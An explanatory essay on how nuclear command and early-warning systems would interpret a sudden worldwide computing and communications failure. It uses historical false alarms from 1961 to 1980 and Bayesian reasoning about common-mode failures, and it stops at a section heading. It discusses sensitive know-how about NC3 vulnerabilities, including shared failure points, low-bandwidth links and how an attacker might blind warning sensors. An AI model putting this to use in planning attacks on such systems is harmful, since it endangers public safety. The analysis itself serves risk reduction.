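# How nuclear command and early-warning systems would read a sudden global loss of computing

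## How nuclear warning and command systems work, and what losing them would mean

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, computers, links, command posts and procedures that a country's leaders use to learn of an attack and send orders to their nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in orbit. The armed services have added to it since the 1950s without an overall design, and its last thorough upgrade was in the 1980s.

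A nuclear command system must ensure that an order from the president always gets through and that no weapon ever goes off without one. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, sum up these demands as "always/never". A sudden worldwide failure of computers and communications would affect both. It could cut leaders off from their forces. It could also convince them that an enemy had caused the failure to begin a disarming first strike (a surprise attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used) or a decapitation strike (an attack on leaders and their communications meant to prevent an order to retaliate).

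A duty officer's suspicions would depend on what still works, so it helps to know how the chain normally operates. This section uses the American system as its example because its operators have published the most about it. Other countries' systems differ a good deal. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Russia's as similarly vast and old and China's as much simpler. India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to the political center, which raises the concern that a single failure could disable either country's whole system.

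### From the launch to the order

Early warning is the detection of missile launches and incoming warheads by satellites and radars. When a missile leaves a silo in Russia, American infrared satellites detect the huge plume of heat from its engine almost at once. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs what happens next from documents and interviews with insiders. The satellites send their data to ground stations, which process it and pass the result to three places: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian warning organization in Colorado Springs; Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

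These satellites detect the heat of burning missile engines. Once the engine cuts out, the warhead coasts through space without a plume, and large ground radars in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts take over the tracking. Each radar has a range of about 3,000 miles and can help estimate where the warhead will land. The radars also provide a check on the satellites, because the two have different weaknesses. Sunlight, for example, may cause a false detection in a heat sensor but does not produce a radar echo. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, an attack should therefore be confirmed by two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and radars.

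Then people have to decide what the data mean. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its nuclear handbook, divides this work into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Sensors report, staff compare the reports with one another and with intelligence, officers check the automated displays by holding voice conferences with the sensor sites, and the NORAD commander judges whether an attack on North America is under way. In a computer failure, the voice check could be the most useful of the four steps, because officers can ask the crew beside the radar whether they believe their own screen. The Cheyenne Mountain Complex is the center for merging sensor data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

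Robert Kehler, a retired general who once headed Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the president is normally the last to join the call, after advisers have tried to confirm the event and more senior people have joined. In a massive surprise attack, the officers on duty would probably bring the president in immediately. The president can choose a prepared strike option from a briefcase that a military aide carries, and proves his identity with a code on a card. The command center turns the choice into a coded message of about 150 characters. Crews at the missile silos and on the submarines compare its authentication codes with codes in their own safes. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five two-person crews. The votes of two crews are enough to launch, and nobody can recall a missile after it has launched.

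The times in the table come from Knight-Boyle, the Congressional Research Service's brief on launch authority, and *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* by the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis.

| Step | Approximate time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Almost at once | Knight-Boyle |
| Radars pick up a long-range missile in mid-flight | 10 minutes after launch, depending on where it started | Knight-Boyle |
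| Missiles from Russian territory arrive | 30 minutes after launch | Congressional Research Service |
| Missiles from submarines near the American coast arrive | 15 minutes after launch | Congressional Research Service |
| The president considers and decides | Under 10 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| The same, by a stricter reckoning | 2 to 3 minutes at best | Lewis |
| The command center sends the order | 1 minute | Knight-Boyle |
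| Land-based missiles fire | As little as 2 minutes after the order | Knight-Boyle |
| Submarine missiles are ready to fire | 15 minutes after the order | Knight-Boyle |

The two figures for how long the president has to decide are compatible. Lewis subtracts the time officers need to confirm that an attack is real and the time the silo missiles need to launch and get clear, which leaves very little.

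The half-hour deadline does not apply to every weapon. Missile submarines at sea are a second-strike force, able to survive a first strike and retaliate, so their captains can wait. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. The pressure to act quickly comes from the missile silos, whose positions any attacker knows, and from the command system itself. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes the case for a rapid response as resting on the "acute vulnerability" of American command and communications. In a computing failure, a president whose submarines were safe might still wonder whether he could reach them an hour later.

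### Launch on warning and launch under attack

Launch under attack means firing missiles after sensors have detected an incoming attack but before it destroys those missiles. Many writers treat "launch on warning" as a synonym. Those who distinguish the terms usually do so by the evidence required. Launch on warning could follow a first report from the satellites alone, while launch under attack requires confirmation from several independent sensors. American officials care about the difference. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, published in War on the Rocks, cites a State Department denial that the country has any launch-on-warning doctrine. Russian specialists often use "launch under attack" to mean retaliation after warheads have exploded.

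Records published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that American war planning has included prompt launch since the late 1970s, and they include criticism of it from inside the White House. James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019), objected that a president who must decide so quickly may respond to a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack.

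Sources differ on how strict the two-sensor rule is. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Department of Defense says less strictly that two sources "help clarify" the situation and make the assessment as credible as possible. In Knight-Boyle's account, the president could be on the line minutes after a launch and could give the order before any radar had reported. Dual phenomenology is therefore better understood as a standard for weighing evidence, which a frightened leader could set aside, than as a strict requirement. Greg Weaver, another of Knight-Boyle's interviewees, told her that even when both kinds of sensor agree, "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty."

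Both terms assume that a sensor has detected missiles, so neither covers a loss of the warning system itself. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of American nuclear policy, did address attacks on command and control. It threatened to consider using nuclear weapons if an adversary carried out such an attack, as Acton (2018) pointed out in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*. Under such a policy, a network failure could become a reason to use nuclear weapons even with no missile in the air. The decision would then depend on attribution, which means establishing who or what caused the failure.

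### How much of it runs on ordinary networks

The Department of Defense describes its communications as having two layers. The everyday layer uses secure and ordinary telephone lines, undersea cables, and military and commercial satellites. The second, called the "thin-line", is a smaller set of survivable links that must keep the president connected to the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and designated commanders under any conditions, including nuclear war.

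Even the thin-line is not wholly separate from the civilian world. *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (Guerrero, 2019) lists four kinds of link in it. One is a wired network, which Guerrero compares to a commercial long-distance carrier's and whose survival he calls highly questionable. The other three use radio. Hardened Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites relay messages despite jamming and nuclear effects, line-of-sight radio covers short distances, and very-low-frequency transmitters carry orders to submerged submarines, using signals that travel thousands of miles and penetrate some way into seawater.

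Guerrero puts the satellite links' capacity at 19,200 bits per second in good conditions and 75 in bad ones. At eight bits to a character, a 150-character launch order is 1,200 bits, so it would take 16 seconds at the slowest rate. That rate is too slow for a voice call, let alone a radar picture. A badly damaged system would therefore still be able to send a launch order after losing the data needed to judge whether it was justified. Engineers had good reason to build it this way, since deterrence depends on the order getting through, but giving the order priority is uncomfortable in an unexplained blackout.

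The older equipment has some protection because it isn't connected to the internet. The Department of Defense says this isolation keeps its exposure to cyberattack minimal. A faulty update or self-spreading program that crippled offices and airlines would have no direct way to reach it. That advantage is shrinking, because the department also requires modern systems to work on internet-like networks and has looked to commercial systems for future improvements. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of sustaining and modernizing NC3 at $154 billion for 2025 through 2034. New warning satellites, hardened communications satellites and airborne command posts are coming, and Cortino and Murphy expect the command posts to enter service in the mid to late 2030s. Old and new equipment will run side by side for at least a decade.

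Command posts and missile sites also draw electricity from the commercial grid, with generators and batteries as backup. A blackout would not shut them down at once, but the generators would eventually run out of fuel. Cold War planners took this weakness seriously. Bracken (2020) recalls in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* that many war games opened with Soviet nuclear bursts high over Nebraska, intended to knock out the power and telephone networks.

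If the fixed headquarters fail, command can move to aircraft. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can carry the president or defense secretary, and the smaller E-6B can relay orders to submarines and launch the silo missiles itself. Cortino and Murphy write that one E-4B is always airborne, but the Department of Defense describes one on the ground, ready to take off within minutes. The official account is probably safer to rely on, and it implies a delay before the E-4B could take over.

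Most nuclear warning and command systems also serve ordinary military operations, an overlap that analysts call entanglement. Damage to a shared satellite, radar or link therefore affects both nuclear and non-nuclear tasks. Scholars disagree about how much danger this adds. At a minimum, someone who jams a satellite to hamper troops in a regional war may also be interfering with a nuclear command link, and the satellite's owner has to guess which was intended.

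### Four kinds of loss

A failure might disable the sensors, the computers that process their data, the communications between posts, or only the surrounding civilian networks and power. The people on duty would face a quite different situation in each case.

If the sensors failed, staff could still communicate but would have less information to pass on. Without satellites, NORAD would have to rely on its radars, which would detect a long-range missile about ten minutes into its flight, with perhaps twenty minutes left. If it lost the radars instead, it would still see launches at once but would lose track of the warheads when the engines burned out. In either case, NORAD could not fully meet the two-sensor standard.

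That standard reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real attack. Take two independent sensors, each of which detects a real attack 90 percent of the time. If either can raise the alarm, the pair misses only 1 attack in 100. If both must agree, it misses 19 in 100. But if each sensor gives a false alarm once in 100 occasions, both will do so together only once in 10,000. If one sensor fails, a strict rule requiring agreement produces no alarm at all. Frank Nuño, a naval officer, and Vaughn Standley, a scientist who managed research on detecting nuclear explosions from space, describe a version of this problem in War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*. Insiders call it "silent sensor syndrome".

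If missile warning fails completely, detectors aboard the GPS navigation satellites may still show whether a nuclear weapon has gone off. They sense the flash, radiation and radio pulse of a nuclear explosion, including one in space. Strategic Command has a set procedure for reporting such detonations, which the Nautilus Institute describes in its analysis of the command's missile-warning instruction.

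If the processing computers fail, the sensors still work, but their data is no longer combined into a single picture. Displays in Colorado might freeze or go dark. They might also show false information, which is worse because operators can at least tell that a blank screen has failed. Radar crews would still have whatever their local equipment displays, and the telephones would work, so officers could call each site and piece together a rough picture. This would be slow, and they would have little time. The reports would be decent evidence unless the sites depended on the same faulty software as the center. That would be a common-mode failure, in which several supposedly independent systems fail from one shared cause.

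To an officer at headquarters, a communications failure can look exactly like a sensor failure, because in both cases the data stop. A radar crew may be watching an empty sky with no way to report it. The first job is to find out whether the instrument or the connection has failed by trying another route, such as a different telephone network, a satellite terminal, or a radio relay through an aircraft. Radio reception can also help identify the cause. Guerrero notes that during the atmospheric nuclear tests, very-low-frequency signals came through unaffected, while higher bands were blacked out for minutes to days. Software faults don't affect the upper atmosphere, so an operator who can still reach distant stations on shortwave when every computer in the building is dead has some reason to doubt that a nuclear explosion high overhead caused the trouble.

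Cut communications also leave the forces without information from headquarters. Transmissions to submarines run one way, from about ten fixed sites around the world, so headquarters cannot tell from the link itself whether a message arrived. A launch crew or submarine captain who hears nothing has to follow standing instructions. These may include predelegation, which is authority to use nuclear weapons given in advance to someone below the head of government. Bracken writes that the United States clarified such arrangements in the 1980s, along with the line of succession and procedures for finding out who was still alive to take charge.

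The warning system would be least affected if civilian networks and power failed but military sensors and links kept working, although this case would seem the most dramatic to everyone else. Officers on generator power would still see satellite and radar data showing no missiles. That is far better than having no readings, because it is evidence of peace, at least for ballistic missiles, whereas a sensor failure could have many explanations. But the officers would lack context, since they couldn't reach the airlines, the news, the power companies or most off-duty experts, and might not be able to reach foreign governments.

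Bracken finds breakdowns in command and communications during the attacks of September 11, 2001, even though the hijackers were not targeting communications and the damage was slight by the standards of nuclear war. NORAD asked three times for someone from the Federal Aviation Administration to join the military's emergency conference call. The representative joined fourteen minutes after the first request, which is about the flight time of a missile from a nearby submarine, and he knew nothing about emergency procedures. By Bracken's account, a nuclear exercise that involved loading live warheads onto bombers was under way at the Louisiana base where the president's aircraft was due to refuel. Vladimir Putin sought reassurance about the raised American alert, but the White House could not reach the president to get an answer.

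### Why silence is ambiguous

An attacker has a strong reason to disable the victim's warning and communications systems first. Bracken explains that a country that has lost its communications retaliates late, with poor coordination and only part of its forces. By the 1980s American planners had concluded that communications, more than weapons, were the weak point in their nuclear posture. Nuño and Standley expect a modern surprise attack to include cyberattacks and planted false information, meant to keep watch officers confused for a few more minutes. They worry most that officers will explain away the signs of an attack. At Pearl Harbor in 1941, two radar operators detected the approaching Japanese aircraft, checked their equipment, found no fault and reported the sighting, but headquarters told them the planes were friendly.

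Equipment also fails by itself, and people make mistakes with it. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and sent the whole state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The military had detected nothing. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, even though every network in the islands was working normally.

The odds are easy to judge when a single link breaks. If an ordinary fault cuts a certain line once a year, and a surprise attack that starts by cutting it comes once in a thousand years (both figures are invented), a dead line is a thousand times more likely to mean a fault than an attack. In a tense crisis, an attack becomes more likely, perhaps enormously so, and a dead line is therefore more likely to mean one.

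The failure of every link at once is much harder to put down to chance than the failure of one. If each of three independent links is out of action for one hour a year, the chance that all three are down at a given moment by coincidence is less than one in 600 billion. An officer who loses all three would be right to rule coincidence out, which leaves either a shared cause that nobody had noticed or an enemy. Adding backups makes the system more reliable from day to day, but it also makes a total failure look more deliberate.

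The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think a president and his advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous warning data as an all-out attack, and could always choose to wait. That is plausible when tensions are low and the government trusts its submarines to survive an attack. But Nuño and Standley suggest that if India and Pakistan were on the brink of war, either might mistake a power cut from a solar storm for the effect of a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP). A HEMP is the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere, and it can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. They propose making the satellite data on nuclear detonations public, so that both countries could check that nothing had exploded.

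A global failure would be some evidence against an attack, because an attacker seeking an advantage would be unlikely to disable its own systems too. But a government could draw that conclusion only if it knew that its rival's systems had also failed. To find out, it would need a working line to the rival or some other way of seeing into the rival's country, and both are most likely to be unavailable during a global failure.

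## Silent lines and blinded radars, 1961 to 1968

American officers faced a total silence of this kind before dawn one day in November 1961. The Pentagon kept the episode secret for about four months before the reporter Richard Fryklund described it in the Washington Star, in *4-Minute Nightmare* (1962).

At 5 a.m. in Omaha, lights in the underground headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, indicated trouble at the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). BMEWS then consisted of two giant radar stations, at Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska, that watched for missiles coming over the Arctic. The officers on duty knew that an enemy planning a massive attack would have reason to destroy the radars first, and that its missiles could land within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic. They told their commander, General Thomas Power, and tried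 to call air defense headquarters in Colorado Springs to check, but the lines were dead.

The officers could think of two explanations, an attack or a fault, and both seemed unlikely. The Berlin crisis, a standoff with the Soviet Union over the divided city, was at its height, but intelligence analysts had no reports of Soviet preparations. They also believed the Soviet Union had only enough missiles and bombers to damage the United States and bring about its own destruction. A fault seemed unlikely because duplicate circuits made it impossible, in theory, to lose contact with the radars and the Colorado headquarters at the same moment.

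Without waiting for an answer, Power picked up the red telephone that connected him with every SAC base and ordered all the bombers on alert to taxi to the runways and be ready to take off. They already had hydrogen bombs aboard, and each crew had its list of targets. In Omaha, officers prepared for war while looking for a defect in their own equipment. After slightly more than four minutes the lines came back. The radars were intact and nobody had attacked Colorado Springs. SAC let the bombers keep taxiing as a precaution, and 12½ minutes after Power's order half of its bomber force was ready to take off. Power then returned the bombers to routine alert.

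Even a takeoff order would not have started a war by itself. The bombers would have turned back unless they received a second order to proceed, and Fryklund reckoned that commanders would have had at least two hours to look for other signs of an attack. His Pentagon sources were anxious to stress these safeguards, so his account is probably the most comforting version of events. The safeguards also depended on the weapons being bombers rather than missiles.

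### Where the lines met

The cause was a design mistake. The lines meant to back one another up all met at one point, and the trouble occurred there. By April 1962 the lines no longer met anywhere, but the Pentagon would not say what had failed.

*History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study by Thomas Ray, helps explain how an elaborate network could have such a simple weakness. Each radar station had two routes to Colorado Springs. From Thule, one went by undersea cable to Newfoundland and then by microwave relay through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and continued through Labrador. From Clear, one route followed the Alaska Highway, and the other went down the coast by radio and undersea cable before crossing the country from California. Fishing trawlers broke some of the cables, but because each station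 had a second route, a broken cable could not silence it.

All four routes ended in Colorado Springs, where the display center sent the radar picture on to SAC. A break between Colorado and Omaha would have cut SAC off from both radar stations' data and from air defense headquarters. The officers treated the dead telephones as support for the warning lights, though both probably came from the same fault.

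Later retellings date the outage to 24 November but disagree about the details. The blog Disaster-Wise (2014) calls it the "Black Forest Incident", after the road where the relay station stood. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* and a list of close calls from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation each give another version.

| Account | Radar stations cut off | What failed | How SAC learned there was no attack |
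|---|---|---|---|
| Fryklund | Two | Undisclosed, at the point where the lines met | The lines came back |
| Disaster-Wise | Names only Thule | A microwave link, through a telephone technician's error | Short-wave radio |
| Nuclear Age Peace Foundation | Three | A relay station, after a motor overheated | A B-52 bomber near Thule reached the station by radio |
| Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung | Three | An AT&T switch | A bomber contacted one of the stations |

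Two radar stations were operating at the time, as Fryklund wrote. Ray records that Clear began operating on 30 September 1961 and that the third station, at Fylingdales in England, did not do so until September 1963. The early sources don't establish what broke, though every version that names a place puts it in Colorado. A bomber could plausibly have relayed a radio call during the same four minutes. But the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's claim that only this contact prevented a response is hard to accept, because the lines came back by themselves and no bomber had orders to take off.

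### How a shared point changes the odds

SAC's officers were right that several independent lines would hardly ever fail together. They were wrong about the lines being independent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much that error matters:

Posterior odds of attack = prior odds × P(silence given attack) ÷ P(silence given no attack)

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the lines went dead, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. Every number in this example is an assumption. Suppose the prior odds are 1 in 100,000 and half of all attacks would begin by silencing the lines, so P(silence given attack) is 0.5.

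If three independent lines each have a 0.001 chance of being down, the chance of losing all three by accident is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. Dividing 0.5 by that gives 500 million, and multiplying by the prior odds gives posterior odds of 5,000 to 1 for an attack. An attack that was a remote possibility before the silence is now nearly certain. If instead all three lines run through one shared point with a 0.001 chance of being down, the same division gives only 500. The posterior odds are then 1 to 200, so an attack is still very unlikely.

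A real officer wouldn't know which of these descriptions was correct. Suppose he trusted the wiring diagram but allowed a 1 in 100 chance that the wiring had a shared point nobody had noticed.

| What the officer believes about the lines | Chance of silence without an attack | Odds after the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly independent | 1 in 1 billion | 5,000 to 1 for an attack |
| 1 in 100 chance of a hidden shared point | About 1 in 100,000 | 2 to 1 against |
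| Certainly one shared point | 1 in 1,000 | 200 to 1 against |

On these figures, a 1 in 200 chance of a hidden flaw in the network is enough to bring the odds down to even, so a small doubt about the engineering removes almost all of the apparent proof. The officer can have that doubt without finding a flaw, simply by remembering that networks have them. Common-mode failure matters so much in interpreting a blackout because the more redundancy a network has on paper, the more the conclusion depends on the network working as designed.

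The result also depends on the prior odds. If the Berlin crisis had made an attack a hundred times more likely, with prior odds of 1 in 1,000, the odds would have been only 2 to 1 against an attack, even with the shared point. SAC also had a recent reason to think about cut lines. Disaster-Wise notes that someone had dynamited microwave towers in May 1961, and that most analysts expected a first strike to begin with sabotage. That history makes a deliberate cut more believable, but it also suggests that the cut could be sabotage unconnected to a missile attack, which the formula above leaves out.

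Power's order was reasonable at almost any of these odds, since moving bombers to a runway does far less harm than losing them on the ground. But an adversary may be watching the bombers move. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how a false alarm could grow: one side raises its readiness while it checks the warning, the other sees this and does the same, and the first takes that response as confirmation. No Soviet reaction appears in the accounts of 1961, though four minutes left little time for one.

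### The Bomb Alarm System and the blackout of 1965

American analysts had worried that headquarters could go silent even before the outage. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) quotes a 1960 Pentagon study which estimated that the president would have between zero and about 25 minutes to decide on a response. The upper figure assumed that the whole warning and command system worked perfectly and that the enemy made no effective use of submarine missiles or sabotage. The study also estimated that about 35 Soviet missiles would have a better than 90 percent chance of destroying the entire higher command. Power said that without communications, "all I command is my desk."

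The 1960 study called one apparent remedy, predelegating authority to lower commanders, "dangerous in the extreme" under the conditions of the time. If an accident interrupted control from above, those commanders could not tell whether an attack had caused it. The study instead proposed connecting fixed and mobile command posts with reliable communications and detectors of nuclear explosions, so that a mobile post could take over when the fixed ones stopped working.

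The Air Force soon had a detector network of this sort, the Bomb Alarm System. The telegraph company Western Union built it, and it entered service on 1 September 1962. According to *NUDET, Bomb Alarm and B/C Reporting Systems*, a chapter from a declassified military history, it had sensors at 98 places in the continental United States and at the radar stations at Thule and Clear. It automatically reported the time and location of any nuclear explosion to NORAD and other military and civilian agencies. The cost of leasing circuits delayed the installation of sensors at the third radar station. By the start of 1966, NORAD (1966) counted 99 instrumented areas and 12 display centers.

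According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the display showed green for a working sensor, yellow for one that had stopped working or lost contact, and red for one that had detected the flash of a nuclear explosion. Light travels faster than blast, so a sensor near a target had a moment to send the red signal before the blast destroyed it.

This was a good answer to the problem of 1961. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the alarm at a site would turn red in 99 of 100 nuclear strikes. If the lines go dead and the light turns any color but red, the odds of a nuclear strike fall by a factor of 100. SAC's mistaken 5,000 to 1 would have become 50 to 1, and the correct 200 to 1 against would have become 20,000 to 1 against. But the alarm could rule out only a nuclear explosion, not sabotage, because cutting the wires would also have turned the light yellow.

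Its major test came on 9 November 1965. According to EBSCO's *Power Failure of 1965*, a relay at Canada's Sir Adam Beck power station reacted to a nonexistent overload, setting off failures that spread through the connected grid. Within ten minutes, 80,000 square miles of the northeastern United States and Canada had lost electricity, and more than 600,000 subway passengers were stranded.

Every bomb alarm in the affected area should have turned yellow, but circuit errors turned two of them, in different cities, red. On the display, it looked as if nuclear weapons had exploded in both cities and caused the power failure. The command center of the Office of Emergency Planning, the civilian agency responsible for national emergencies, went on full alert. The military apparently did not, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that the radars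 had shown no missiles.

The two red lights were another common-mode failure. Both faults seem to have been harmless while the power was on, and both appeared when it went off. An engineer who assumed that false reds were rare and independent would have thought two together practically impossible. The system thus gave false reports during the kind of event it was built to interpret. Routine operation would not have exposed the faults, and probably only a test that cut the power would have. A worldwide blackout would put many circuits into untested conditions at the same time.

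The Air Force was meanwhile working on a detector that combined optical sensors with seismic and electromagnetic ones, and had a prototype around Washington. With this detector, officers could have recognized a circuit error that imitated a flash, because there would have been no matching ground shock or radio pulse.

### A bomber over Thule

By January 1968, NORAD could learn what was happening at Thule through the direct radio link, the station's bomb alarm, or a message relayed through a B-52 flying nearby. The bomber was on airborne alert, SAC's practice of keeping nuclear-armed aircraft in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. The relay was much like the independent check that, in some retellings, had ended the alarm of 1961.

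On 21 January a fire broke out aboard the bomber. The pilot prepared for an emergency landing at Thule, but the situation got worse and the crew had to bail out before anyone could tell SAC headquarters. The empty plane flew over the base and hit the ice seven miles offshore. Its fuel and the conventional explosives in its hydrogen bombs exploded. There was no nuclear explosion, but engineers in 1968 could not guarantee that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosives in such a weapon would never cause one.

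The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), considered what would have followed if the plane had crashed into the radar station. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, whose list relies on Sagan where accounts conflict, describes the signals NORAD would have received if a weapon had also gone off. The direct radio would have gone dead, as would the relay through the lost bomber, and the bomb alarm would have shown red. Together, these signals would have indicated an enemy strike on the station and the aircraft watching over it.

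Officers in Washington would have had trouble guessing the truth. The route map that the president had approved showed no flight near Thule, and SAC had apparently changed the route without telling the White House. Officers there would have given almost no weight to an accident they did not know was possible. The bomber was supposed to provide independent evidence about the station, but it flew so close that one accident could disable both.

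If the plane had hit the station without a nuclear explosion, the bomb alarm should have turned yellow, which would have been useful evidence against a strike if the circuits worked better than they had in 1965. With or without an explosion, NORAD would also have had radars in Alaska and England, with some overlap in coverage, and their failure to detect missiles would have counted against an attack. Sagan's argument therefore shows that an accident could have looked convincingly like the first blow of an attack, but not that a president would have retaliated because of it.

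Wentworth repeats a story that the crash did cause a false alarm. A late friend of his, a telephone worker at Thule, told him that the bomber hit the bomb alarm's cable and that SAC believed for some time that a nuclear bomb had struck the base. The account is second-hand, and it would be odd for a plane that crashed seven miles out on the ice to hit a cable outside a building on the base. The United States ended airborne alert the day after the crash, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' report *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

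### The Sun and the radars, May 1967

The widest failure of the decade had come eight months before the crash and involved no broken equipment. On 23 May 1967 a series of eruptions on the Sun produced an enormous burst of radio noise, which reached the Earth about eight minutes later. Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues reconstructed its effect on the American warning system in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (2016), using scientific records and the memories of people who were there.

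BMEWS sent out radio pulses at 440 megahertz and detected their faint echoes. Late that day by Greenwich time, the Sun was above the horizon at all three stations, including the newer one in England. It was low in the sky, roughly where the antennas were pointing, and the one at Thule pointed almost straight at it. Antennas facing elsewhere probably picked up some of the noise from the side or behind. No observatory measured the Sun at exactly 440 megahertz, but at 606 megahertz the burst reached a then-record 373,000 solar flux units, the standard measure of the Sun's radio output. By comparison, about 1,000 units may begin to cause problems for a cell phone mast whose antennas point at a rising or setting Sun.

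The operators had never seen anything like it and understandably mistook it for deliberate jamming. An attacker would want to blind all three stations, and commanders regarded full-scale jamming of warning sensors as a potential act of war. According to Ray, NORAD's displays were built to show signs of jamming, among other things, and the Air Force had been seeking money for protection against it since tests in 1961. NORAD had accepted a major upgrade to BMEWS as fully operational eight days before the burst, so a worn-out or unfinished system was not the obvious explanation. The war in Vietnam was escalating, and the Six-Day War between Israel and its neighbors was two weeks away.

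Unlike SAC in 1961, NORAD had people in the same building whose job was to know about the alternative explanation. The Air Force's solar forecasting unit had started with one forecaster and one observer in the autumn of 1965, and had since moved into NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain headquarters. It received reports from observatories in several countries and briefed NORAD routinely. The unit's leader, Colonel C. K. Anderson, and his staff, notably Major Donald Sherry and Captain Lee Snyder, used the observatories' data to persuade senior officers that the Sun was a likely cause.

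Snyder later described two parts of the reasoning to the University of Colorado Boulder (2016). All three radar sites were in sunlight, so they could receive the Sun's radio emissions, and the "jamming" weakened as those emissions weakened. The sunlight was necessary for a solar explanation but was weak evidence for it, since the far north has almost continuous daylight in late May and the two Arctic stations would have been in sunlight on any day that week. The matching decline was much stronger evidence, because a Soviet jammer had no reason to follow the Sun's output, but officers had to wait for the noise to fade before they could use it. At the height of the alarm, the most valuable evidence must have been the observatories' reports of extraordinary solar activity, which came from instruments outside the warning system.

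Once the officers knew that a solar flare had disrupted the radars, they no longer had reason to think an attack was under way, because the Soviet Union could not have caused a flare to cover one. There was still a temporary gap in radar coverage, but the risk of attack was no higher than on an ordinary day.

SAC had meanwhile put additional forces on "ready to launch" status, according to the University of Colorado Boulder. In SAC's alert drills, crews ran to their planes in the first stage, started the engines in the second, taxied to the runway in the third, and took off in the fourth, which was the rarest. Delores Knipp and colleagues conclude that in 1967 the bombers did not take off but were in position to do so. Knipp told CBS News that NORAD's forecasters were still trying to convince the chain of command while SAC was readying aircraft. She said the information from each apparently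 crossed at the Pentagon on its way to the president.

Accounts differ on how long the uncertainty lasted. A participant named Buckles told National Geographic that he and his colleagues identified a natural cause in about ten minutes, while EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* reports that commanders became confident of it within an hour. Both could be right if one team found the answer quickly and then needed time to persuade everyone else. Even ten minutes would have been most of the warning time the radars provided.

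There is less evidence for the military side of the story than for the solar side. Several of Knipp's co-authors were Air Force weather officers, and the paper relies on their recollections and on online tributes written after Anderson's death in 2015. According to an official account from the early 1980s, agencies unaware of the solar storm "made uninformed decisions", but the account does not specify those decisions. No one has published an operations log showing which bombers moved and when. It seems safe to accept that commanders suspected jamming and raised the readiness of some aircraft, but it is harder to judge how close anyone came to ordering them into the air.

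Knipp and colleagues also worry that bombers might have been difficult or impossible to recall through the radio interference, since SAC trained crews to complete their mission unless clearly called back. Fryklund's description of the rules in 1961 suggests instead that a radio blackout would have brought the bombers home, because crews were to turn around unless they received a further order. Failure to recall bombers would then have been a danger mainly with crews who had already received the order to attack. Even so, a mass takeoff could have alarmed the Soviet Union, and American leaders would have struggled to stay in touch with the planes.

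X-rays from the solar flares also disturbed the upper atmosphere, making shortwave radio fade across the daylit side of the Earth. That evening, fast-moving particles from the Sun began to disrupt shortwave communication near the North Pole, where outages continued for more than a week. A magnetic storm arrived on 25 May, interfering with satellite signals and making it harder for NORAD to track objects in orbit. In retellings of the 1961 incident, SAC checked on its radars by shortwave radio and through a relay from a bomber near Thule. A similar check during the solar storm might well have failed, and an officer could have taken the loss of radio contact as further proof of an attack.

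This limits the value of shortwave as a test for a nuclear explosion high overhead. Clear reception is still evidence against an explosion, but the Sun can also silence distant stations. If they are silent, the officer needs a solar observatory or a detector of nuclear explosions to tell which is the cause.

The Air Force responded within months by setting up a formal section to forecast conditions in the upper atmosphere, and by 1969 the section was working around the clock. In July 2002 its successors issued a warning after observing a solar flare with strong radio bursts, and a radar site under NORAD confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds". The interference had made the radar display incoming objects that did not exist.

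## Computers that reported attacks: NORAD in 1979 and 1980, the Soviet satellites in 1983

The interference of 2002 put false objects on one radar site's display. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's main warning display, which combined reports from many sensors, showed a whole Soviet nuclear attack. Geoffrey Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the time at shortly before 9 a.m. The attack looked realistic because the data came from a test scenario of a mass Soviet strike, which had somehow reached the live system. A computer fault can produce false evidence of an attack as well as cut off reports, and officers need different checks to catch false evidence than to catch missing reports.

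### The conference calls

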